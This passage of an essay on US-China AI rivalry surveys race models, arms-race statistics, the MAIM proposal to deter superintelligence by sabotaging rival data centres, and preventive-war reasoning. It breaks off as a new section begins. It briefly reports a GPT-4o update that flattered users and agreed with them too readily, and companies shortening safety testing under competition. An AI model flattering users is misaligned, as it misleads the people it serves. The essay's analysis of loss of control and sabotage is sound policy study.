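
Governments cannot see each other's plans, so they look for clues in each other's laws, which are easy to find. American officials cite China's 2017 intelligence law as a reason to keep Huawei's equipment out of phone networks, arguing that the company could not refuse to spy. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance gave the Chinese government a similar reason to replace American technology. Both governments had sensible concerns and responded by restricting trade.

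Experiments show that people are more willing to attack governments they disapprove of. Tomz and Weeks (2013) described an imaginary country that was developing nuclear weapons and asked Americans and Britons whether they would support a strike against it. When the country was a democracy, support was about 11 points lower in the United States and 13 points lower in Britain. Respondents saw a democracy as less threatening and thought it less moral to attack one. In a later study, Tomz and Weeks found that Americans were also more willing to attack a country that violated human rights, a finding that could apply to a government known for repressive surveillance.

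But Bell and Quek repeated this kind of experiment in China in 2018 and found the same reluctance to attack democracies. If difference itself made people hostile, the Chinese respondents would have been more willing to attack a democracy than another autocracy. These studies also measure what the public would support in a crisis, and leaders can decide otherwise.

Even calls for restraint can arouse suspicion. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to keep it under human control. An American who distrusts China can see Xi's appeal as an attempt to slow down the leader in AI, while a Chinese official can see Trump's refusal as a bid for dominance. Both interpretations depend more on the existing rivalry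 than on what either man said.

### Surveillance exports and rival blocs

If countries that buy Chinese surveillance systems became dependent on China, the world could divide into hostile groups. A quarrel between two small states might then draw in the great powers. There is some evidence that buyers side with China diplomatically. In July 2019, 22 mostly Western countries signed a letter to the United Nations criticising China's treatment of Muslims in Xinjiang, and 37 countries, including Russia and Saudi Arabia, soon signed another defending it. Many of the 37 had bought Chinese technology, but they had other reasons to please China, such as loans and trade.

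The buyers of surveillance technology have not formed a military bloc. Most deals involve sellers outside China, and many governments buy from several countries at once. The United Arab Emirates hosts American troops and uses Huawei equipment. In 2021 it suspended talks to buy the F-35 fighter when Washington worried that Huawei's network could expose the plane's secrets. In 2024 its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment and received $1.5 billion from Microsoft. The Emirates had to choose between American and Chinese offers of technology, but it did not have to join either side in a war.

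### Spying and the pursuit of exiles

States have tolerated a great deal of surveillance across borders, even though it interferes with other countries directly and might seem the most likely of the four to start a conflict. In 2015 the American government discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen personnel and background-check records on about 22 million people. In 2024 it found Chinese hackers in the networks of American telephone companies, including systems that police use for wiretaps. It responded to the second intrusion with sanctions and continued to spy on China.

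Research on hacking finds similar restraint. Valeriano and Maness (2014) counted 110 cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. These involved only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals, and most did little damage. In experiments by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. These studies predate AI agents that can find and exploit software flaws, so they are a weaker guide to attacks that cause widespread damage. A government in a crisis might also mistake spying on its command systems for preparation to attack them.

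Governments also use surveillance to find critics who have fled abroad. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted 1,219 physical attacks, abductions, deportations and similar acts against exiles between 2014 and 2024. It attributed them to 48 governments, and more of them to China than to any other. Some of these acts caused serious diplomatic crises. Turkey's relations with Saudi Arabia deteriorated after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018, but the two countries had reconciled by 2022. Researchers later found that spyware had been used on people close to Khashoggi.

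Albania came closer to a military response than most states. It shelters an Iranian opposition group, and in July 2022 Iranian hackers disabled many of its government's online services. The prime minister considered asking NATO to treat this as an attack on the whole alliance, but Albania expelled Iran's diplomats instead, and the United States imposed sanctions.

Exiles are more likely to cause fighting between states when they are armed. Idean Salehyan (2008) found that states that gave rebels a base had more militarised disputes with the rebels' home country. The home country may send troops across the border to destroy the camps, as Rwanda did in Congo in 1996. AI could help a government find the camps more quickly, but the dispute would be about the rebels and would exist whatever rules either country had for AI.

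## Whether arms races cut safety and lead to war

A government that would never attack a rival over AI might still use an unsafe system to stay ahead of it. Several researchers have used mathematical models of this choice to work out when a race makes everyone less careful. Whether arms races also lead to war is an older question, which political scientists have tried to answer by counting disputes from 1816 onward.

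### Why close rivals take more risks

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random number representing its capability, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow the work down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster is equally bad for everyone.

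Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on enmity, which also runs from 0 to 1. A rival's success is worth 0.5 to the team at an enmity of 0.5, and 0 at an enmity of 1, the same as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader took complete precautions (a safety level of 1), the follower could win with a safety level just below 0.8. That would be worth almost 0.8 to the follower, compared with 0.5 from letting the leader win. The follower would therefore cut its precautions, and the leader would have to do the same. They stop when the leader's safety level has fallen to 0.4. To overtake the leader at that point, the follower would have to go below 0.2, which would be worth less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 (a 40 percent chance of something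 the follower values at 0.5). The leader therefore wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety equals its advantage in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Closer rivals and bitterer ones both make a disaster more likely:

| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
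| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |

More surprisingly, disaster can be more likely when teams know more about their capabilities. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, both take complete precautions when neither knows even its own capability. The chance of disaster is 33 percent if each knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if its rival is close behind.

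Openness sometimes lowers the chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, with capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance is 42 percent if each team knows both teams' capabilities and 56 percent if each knows only its own. Adding competitors usually raises the chance of disaster. At an enmity of 1, with public capabilities between 0 and 1, it is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

These percentages come from invented capabilities, so they don't measure how likely a real disaster is. The model also assumes that precautions always slow development. In practice, some safety work improves the product, because customers will pay more for a coding agent that reliably follows instructions. The disaster in the model is an AI accident rather than a war.

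### How luck changes the race

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins, but research depends partly on luck. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the lower-scoring state win sometimes. If a state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e is about 2.718 and *m* is what they call the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and an 88 percent chance if *m* is 10.

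Most races become more dangerous as they become more decisive, because cutting safety gains a state little when luck matters a great deal. Openness helps in a less decisive race, where a state that learns it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up, but it does harm in a very decisive one, where states that learn they are close abandon their precautions. In one set of simulations, openness became more dangerous than secrecy once *m*, the measure of decisiveness, passed 6. At that value, a state with a lead of 0.2 has a 77 percent chance of winning.

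This complicates the case for openness that Sarah Kreps makes in her chapter in Kreps and colleagues. Following one another's progress might make rivals safer while nobody knows which research will work. But it could make them less safe in the last months before AGI, if both sides knew what remained to be done and were close to finishing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", perhaps hoping that the Americans would give up. But the Americans could not see how many missiles he had, so they hurried to build their own. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 also spurred the Americans on, but by showing them that the Soviets were slightly ahead in a close race. The first American satellite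 followed four months later.

The race for the atomic bomb is a better example of lost caution. Physicists published important results on nuclear fission until about 1940, when few were sure that a bomb was feasible. By 1942 the American and British governments thought it was, and the work became secret and urgent. The physicist Edward Teller worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some remained uneasy until the first test in 1945. The project went on taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing, so fear of Germany does not explain all of them.

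Emery-Xu and his co-authors also compare democracies with autocracies. They assume that democracies mind a disaster more, because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it has to respond to its rival's carelessness. If they are right, one government's indifference to accidents could lower safety standards in both countries. But their evidence concerns soldiers' lives and may not apply to AI.

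A large, visible lead looks reassuring in these models because the weaker side gives up. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids a risky technology until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Stafford that a larger gap makes a race between bitter enemies more dangerous. The models also leave out the possibility that the weaker side will attack, so a growing American lead could make an accident less likely but preventive war more tempting.

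### RAND's models of the race to AGI

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries would agree to develop AGI slowly. They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, and assume that one of the two countries will build it first. Each country must choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety.

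The country that builds AGI first gains *A*, and the other gains a smaller amount, *B*, by adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either speeds up, both lose *c*, which stands for the added danger of misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25 percent. Speeding up raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent if its rival is cautious, and from 25 to 50 percent if the rival is speeding up too. Either way, the gain is 25 percentage points, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), or 20. If the rival is speeding up, the country incurs *c* whatever it does, so it should speed up too. If the rival is cautious, the country should speed up only if *c* is less than 20.

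| | Payoffs if *c* is 10 | Payoffs if *c* is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one speeds up | 70 for that country, 30 for the other | 40 for that country, 0 for the other |
| Both speed up | 50 each | 20 each |

When *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 50, when they would each have got 60 if both had been cautious. When *c* is more than 20, they are in a coordination game. Neither would want to break an agreement to be cautious, but if each expects the other to race, both will race.

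The more dangerous both governments think a race is, the less they need to trust each other. When *c* is 40, speeding up gains a country 20, but it also loses 40 if its rival would otherwise have been cautious. Caution is therefore better only if the country thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be cautious. If *c* were 100, the threshold would be 20 percent.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two governments agree about the prize and the danger, but American and Chinese leaders may not. A government that believes in a decisive prize can start a race with one that does not. Suppose *c* is 10 and China thinks that being first is worth only 40, not 100. China then gains 5 by speeding up, so it would rather be cautious if America were cautious too. But America gains 20 and races regardless, so China also races.

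This result depends on the model's assumption that one country's haste creates all of the danger and a second country's adds none. If *c* were 40 with one country racing and 80 with two, a country that joined the race would end up with −20 instead of 0. It would do better to be cautious whatever its rival did. Abraham and her co-authors accept that a second racer might increase the danger, but nobody knows by how much.

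They also let the countries choose a pace when AGI may or may not arrive in each period. If *c* is 10, speeding up against a cautious rival gains a country 10 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving this year, a country will stay cautious as long as caution brings it about 1 more than racing in a year without AGI. If the chance is 50 percent, caution has to bring it more than 10 more. Countries that believe AGI is close will therefore find restraint harder. Even when AGI is far away, the condition is hard to meet, because faster releases usually earn companies more money.

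In another RAND model, Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the countries can deliberately harm each other. Cooperation between America and China would produce the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. The danger grows when Root adds repeated rounds, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI. The two countries can cooperate once they face mounting common risks, such as misuse or the spread of AGI to others, and they do so by preventing that spread.

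In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why America and China are spending faster on AGI while admitting that it could be catastrophic, when investors who are very unsure about a new technology usually gain by waiting. Tan's answer is that waiting helps only if the opportunity will still be there later, and each country fears that the other will take it.

In these models, the danger of a race depends above all on how much better it is to be first than second. None of them shows that a race is under way, or how dangerous one would be.

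### How often arms races have ended in war

Michael Wallace published the best-known figures in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), a study of 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each side's arms spending was growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates. If the product was high, he counted the dispute as following an arms race. Of the 28 such disputes, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

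Critics found several problems with how Wallace counted. Multiplying growth rates can make one country's build-up look like a race. If one side's spending grows by 20 percent a year and the other's by 2 percent, the product is 40, which is higher than the 36 from both growing by 6 percent. Wallace also split each world war into many pairs of countries, so a single chain of decisions in 1914 or 1939 was counted as many separate cases. One of his cases was the Soviet Union's attack on Japan in 1945, when Japan had already been at war for years.

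Diehl (1983), also in a paper called *Arms Races and Escalation*, corrected the counting and looked for build-ups by both sides. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed such build-ups became wars. That was about twice the rate for other disputes, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. About 85 percent of all the disputes had no arms race before them, so Diehl's finding that almost 77 percent of the wars had none is not strong evidence that arms races are harmless.

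Susan Sample (1997) tried to settle the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* by combining several measures of arms races with several lists of disputes. She found a significant link between arms races and war in every combination, and leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference.

| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
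|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | about 25% | about 13% |
| Sample (one of several calculations) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

By Sample's figures, a dispute was about three times as likely to become a war if it followed an arms race, though roughly three-quarters of the disputes that followed arms races still ended without war.

All these studies begin with disputes that have already started, so they cannot show whether arming prevents disputes. For example, rivals who arm might have four disputes and one war, while the same number of rivals who do not arm have 40 disputes and four wars. Disputes between the armed rivals would be more likely to become wars (25 percent versus 10 percent), but those rivals would fight only a quarter as many wars. A researcher who looked only at disputes would conclude that arming was dangerous, even though it had reduced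 the number of wars.

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by identifying arms races first and then looking for disputes. They studied pairs of strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993 and found that those in arms races had more disputes and more wars. This is the best evidence against the idea that matching a rival's weapons generally deters the rival.

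### Whether the weapons or the rivalry are to blame

Countries usually arm against each other because they already have a quarrel, and the same quarrel may also cause the war. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by calling for research to establish whether arms races cause wars directly, contribute to them indirectly or merely accompany them.

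A hypothetical example shows how figures like Sample's could arise even if arming had no effect on the chance of war. Suppose 50 pairs of countries are bitter enemies, each with a 30 percent chance of war, and 40 of these pairs arm. Another 50 pairs have milder quarrels, each with a 4 percent chance of war, and 10 of them arm. About 25 percent of the armed pairs would go to war, compared with 9 percent of the others, which is close to Sample's result.

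Gibler and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing rivals only with other rivals, and by analysing separately what leads to disputes and what leads to war. But some rivalries are much more bitter than others, and a government that already plans to attack will arm before it does so, as Germany did in the 1930s.

The years before 1914 show how hard it is to separate the causes of war. The naval race between Britain and Germany had largely cooled by 1912, and the war began over Serbia. Germany's fear of Russia's growing army, an example of the commitment problem, probably mattered more than the naval race. If so, the number of weapons mattered less than how the balance of power was expected to change over the next few years.

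The statistics are a poor guide to nuclear rivals. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Sample found no link between war and arms races that involved nuclear build-ups, or between war and arms races among the bitterest rivals. America and China have nuclear weapons and a serious quarrel over Taiwan, so the threefold increase in her overall figures may not apply to them.

### Whether AI competition is an arms race

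Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former soldier, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that competition over AI does not fit the usual definition of an arms race. He pointed out that AI has many uses, most of them civilian, and that armed forces spent little on it. One estimate put American military spending on AI research at about $5 billion in 2020, less than 1 percent of the defence budget. Britain and Germany, by contrast, spent heavily on battleships, which they built in direct response to each other.

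Spending has grown since then. In 2025 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026, though that was less than 2 percent of its total request. Parts of that effort do resemble an arms race. In 2023 the Pentagon announced a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, expressly to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The programme had reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

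Scharre's objection weakens any forecast about AI based directly on Wallace's or Sample's figures. It also exposes a weakness in their method, which measures arms races by military spending. Private companies pay for most AI development, and armed forces can adopt the results, so two countries could increase their military power quickly without raising their defence budgets enough to count as an arms race by that measure.

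Scharre also warned that countries afraid of falling behind might use AI systems before testing them properly. Armstrong's model describes the same danger, whether or not anyone calls their competition an arms race.

### Evidence that competition has reduced safety

Most of the evidence on whether races cut safety comes from companies. Miles Brundage had already described shorter testing and policies that let developers relax their safeguards if competitors did. Several releases in 2025 fit his description. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, weeks before it published a safety report. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety report the following month. In April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was wrong, but the company released the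 update because users in trials liked it.

These cases show haste but do not prove that competition caused it. A company may publish a report late because it is disorganised, or release a flawed product because it misread its tests. Anthropic provided more direct evidence in February 2026, when it gave up a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such one-sided promises made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

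Competition has not removed all caution. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help someone make biological weapons. The company may have lost some customers as a result. In Armstrong's model, a company would add such safeguards only if it had a comfortable lead or did not much mind its rivals succeeding.

These companies had more reason to fear one another than any other competitor. Armstrong's "teams" therefore describe American companies better than they describe the United States and China, and an agreement between the two governments would not by itself end the pressure. Rules that applied equally to every American developer might do more.

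The Pentagon has been more explicit about choosing speed. In an AI strategy published in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. He also wanted them to be able to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of release. This is close to the choice in the RAND model, and it was made with a rival in mind. The strategy does not show how many systems have since gone into use with too little testing.

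Hegseth had also cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office from 94 to 46 in May 2025. He said this would save money and remove duplication, so the decision is weak evidence about the effects of competition with China. But the cut left fewer people to check new systems just as he was asking for those systems sooner.

Outsiders know much less about China's armed forces. In a 2024 study of Chinese military journals, Sam Bresnick of CSET found that many Chinese defence experts doubted whether AI systems were reliable enough for combat, and worried that an enemy could deceive the systems. Such doubts might lead commanders to test systems thoroughly. But the journals do not show how long Chinese units test a system before using it, or whether they have shortened those tests to keep up with the United States.

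## Whether a state would attack a rival's AI programme

A government that falls behind in AI could try to slow its rival down instead of speeding up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect powerful states to do this and think the threat could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. Critics doubt the threat would work, and some think it would make war more likely.

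### How the threat of sabotage could keep the peace

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state should fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that kept control might dominate everyone else, and a rival that lost control might cause a disaster far beyond its borders. Other states would therefore want to stop the project before it succeeded. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. An attacker would then have several options, from the mildest to the most severe:

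1. It could covertly sabotage the project, for example by corrupting a training run.
2. It could openly use cyberattacks to disable data centres or the power stations that supply them.
3. It could hit those sites with missiles or drones.
4. It could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

By escalating gradually, the attacker would show that it was serious and give its rival several chances to back down.

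Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage would succeed because leading AI projects need data centres too big and too hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have poor security, and their chips come through a fragile supply chain. If both sides know that either can wreck the other's project, neither gains much from racing to superintelligence, and both have a reason to negotiate limits. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid drastic measures to protect their data centres. They expect MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a verifiable arrangement.

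The comparison with the Cold War is misleading in one respect. The superpowers kept the peace because neither could disarm the other by striking first. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM instead depends on a standing threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

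### Doubts about the threat

AI is taking over AI research gradually, with no single event as unmistakable as a missile launch. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that a state could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Even developers cannot predict what their next model will do, and they often improve it after its main training ends. A rival that waited for full automation before attacking would be waiting until almost the last moment. Abecassis's warning is supported by events in 2026, when even people with inside access to Anthropic disagreed about how far it had automated its research.

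Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not defined "devastating", and nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid. But a state that causes a national blackout knows it has done so, whereas an AI company might cross a rival's threshold without noticing.

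Outsiders would find it even harder to tell. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a state might hide data centres or spread training across many sites. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller feared that each side would watch the other with growing paranoia, leading to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would be hard to observe, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a government that had promised to attack would be under more pressure to act on a bad estimate.

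Sabotage might also achieve too little. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in 2025 that neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can resume from one after an attack. MIRI adds that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, America and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the projects and never stopped them.

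Rehman and his colleagues also point out that a state that gives up its programme for fear of sabotage loses the programme anyway. Suppose a finished programme is worth 100 and sabotage has an 80 percent chance of ruining it. Going ahead is still worth 20 on average, while stopping is worth nothing. The threat works only if failure would also do the state more than 25 in harm, including wrecked equipment. An attacker that could not do that much damage to the project would have to threaten other targets, such as ports or military bases, which would bring both countries closer to war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would help even if it did not stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less alarming ways of developing AI.

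But protecting AI projects could make the situation more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if the projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. The victim of an attack might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

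In a later article for IAPS, Delaney put probabilities on the argument, assuming that America was ahead. He thought it 70 percent likely that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thought it 60 percent likely that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, 60 percent likely that America would back down. Together, these estimates give about a 25 percent chance that China sabotages American AI and America backs down. They also imply a 17 percent chance that China seriously sabotages American AI and America continues anyway, which is the outcome most likely to end in war. These are one person's guesses, but they show that MAIM could fail after the attacks had begun.

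### When an attack would look attractive

Burdette and Demelash ask more generally when a state would be tempted to start a preventive war over AGI. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, they think the danger is greatest if leaders expect that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that these changes will come quickly, and that the first country to develop AGI will keep its lead.

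An example with invented numbers shows how such beliefs affect the choice. Suppose leaders see a 30 percent chance that a rival's AI programme will leave their country helpless, which they count as a loss of 100. Missile strikes would halve that chance, an expected gain of 15. But the strikes also carry a 10 percent chance of war, which the leaders count as a loss of 200, so the expected loss is 20 and they hold back. If they put the danger from the programme at 60 percent, the expected gain rises to 30, which is more than the expected loss, and they attack.

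Suppose a secret cyberattack would reduce the original 30 percent danger by only a tenth, a gain of 3. If it had a 1 percent chance of starting the same war, the expected loss would be 2, so the attack would look worthwhile. Small, deniable attacks can therefore be tempting long before missile strikes are. There is no public evidence that America or China has sabotaged the other's AI training, though successful sabotage might look like an ordinary technical failure.

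In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of their paper, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, whereas the usual worry is about a desperate state that is falling behind. A country that had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might expect to win. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when some Americans urged war before the Soviet Union could build a bomb, but President Truman refused.

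Policy exercises also suggest that beliefs about AGI affect willingness to act against a rival's programme. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes participants debating what to do if China reached AGI first. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity were more willing to recommend action against Chinese AI, though not necessarily an attack. Still, this fits poorly with the argument for MAIM, in which fear of losing control of AI is a second reason for sabotage.

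### What governments did about nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear programme. States were more likely to do so if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign policies differed widely, and if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. States that felt threatened enough would accept serious consequences. America and China fought in Korea, their foreign policies differ widely, and China is highly autocratic, so by these measures an American attack on a Chinese programme looks relatively likely. But unlike China, most of the countries that were actually attacked had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

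| Attacker or possible attacker, and target | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1963–64 | No | America held back, and China tested a bomb |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Yes, a few | The Soviet Union held back, and the two countries began talks |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | No | Israel destroyed a reactor, and Iraq expanded its efforts in secret |
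| Iraq and Israel, 1991 | Yes | Iraqi missiles missed Israel's reactor during the Gulf War, and Israel did not retaliate |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Probably not | America held back and negotiated a freeze |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | No | Israel destroyed a reactor, and Syria did not rebuild it |
| Israel and the United States, and Iran, 2025 | No | They bombed nuclear sites, and were at war with Iran again within a year |

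In these cases, no state attacked a nuclear power's programme unless the attacker was already at war. The results also varied. One attack permanently destroyed the Syrian reactor, but the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's 1981 strike made Iraqi leaders more determined to get a bomb.

The American debate about whether to attack China's nuclear programme is the most useful case for AI, because it involved the same two countries and a fear of a future threat. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also considered air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

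In 1964 a State Department study by Robert Johnson argued against attacking China's nuclear sites. He thought that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power very little, that American intelligence might not have found every important site, and that China could rebuild. In September, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one a month later. It used enriched uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium, so the doubts about intelligence were justified.

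Two of these reasons for restraint apply at least as strongly to AI, because software is harder to see than a uranium plant and developers can copy it to another site. But the most important reason may have been the belief that a Chinese bomb would change little, and leaders who expected AGI to be decisive would not believe that about a rival's AGI.

### Data centres as targets

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two sites in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. Customers in the region lost cloud services.

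The attacks show that fairly cheap weapons can disable a modern data centre, and that a state at war may treat an American company's computers as a target. But they do not show that a state would start a war to stop AI, because Iran was already fighting, the sites served ordinary cloud customers, and there is no sign that the damage delayed a leading model. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas would also carry far greater risks, because the United States has nuclear weapons and the Emirates and Bahrain do not.

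The Gulf could become a tempting place to attack American AI. OpenAI and its partners announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025. A rival could damage an American project by attacking the campus, and might hope for a weaker response than an attack on American soil would bring.

Some Americans now openly discuss strikes on China. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, asks the US government to study how it could stop China from reaching AGI first. His options include diplomacy, stealing the technology, cyberattacks and bombing data centres. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes his proposal as a call to begin preparing. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site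 Developpez.com, Stokes also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

A think tank's proposal can affect what a rival expects even if it is not government policy. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), presents a US think tank's proposal to attack Chinese data centres as an attempt to justify attacking civilian sites over a technology that does not exist yet. Chinese planners who read about the proposal have one more reason to hide or protect their data centres, which would make Chinese progress harder to follow.

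### Taiwan's chip factories

An attacker who wanted to slow American AI would need to hit either many data centres or a few chip factories, mostly TSMC's in Taiwan. China would lose less AI computing power than America if those factories stopped, because export controls already keep many of the best chips from Chinese companies.

Many people have argued that Taiwan's chip factories protect it, because China's wider economy needs them too. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion and, in the first year, reduce China's output by about 17 percent and America's by about 7 percent. Export controls on AI chips weaken this protection, but in a war China would still lose trade, other kinds of chips and access to foreign markets.

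An attack on the factories would also work slowly, because existing chips would keep running. If America's stock of AI chips normally doubled every year, cutting off all new supplies would leave it with about 70 percent of its expected stock after six months and half after a year. This would do little to stop a breakthrough that was only months away. It would set America back more in a race lasting many years, but a state has less reason to risk war over a slow race.

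TSMC is also building factories in Arizona. As they expand, China could gain less by attacking Taiwan, but America might become less willing to defend the island. A Chinese leader who wanted to cut off America's chips would have a reason to act before the new factories were ready.

China claimed Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips, and the chip factories are unlikely to be its main reason to invade. But a war over the island's political status could easily spread to AI. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that either side might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. Delaney adds that such attacks would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun.

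### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller sets out three strategies for discouraging attacks on AI programmes.

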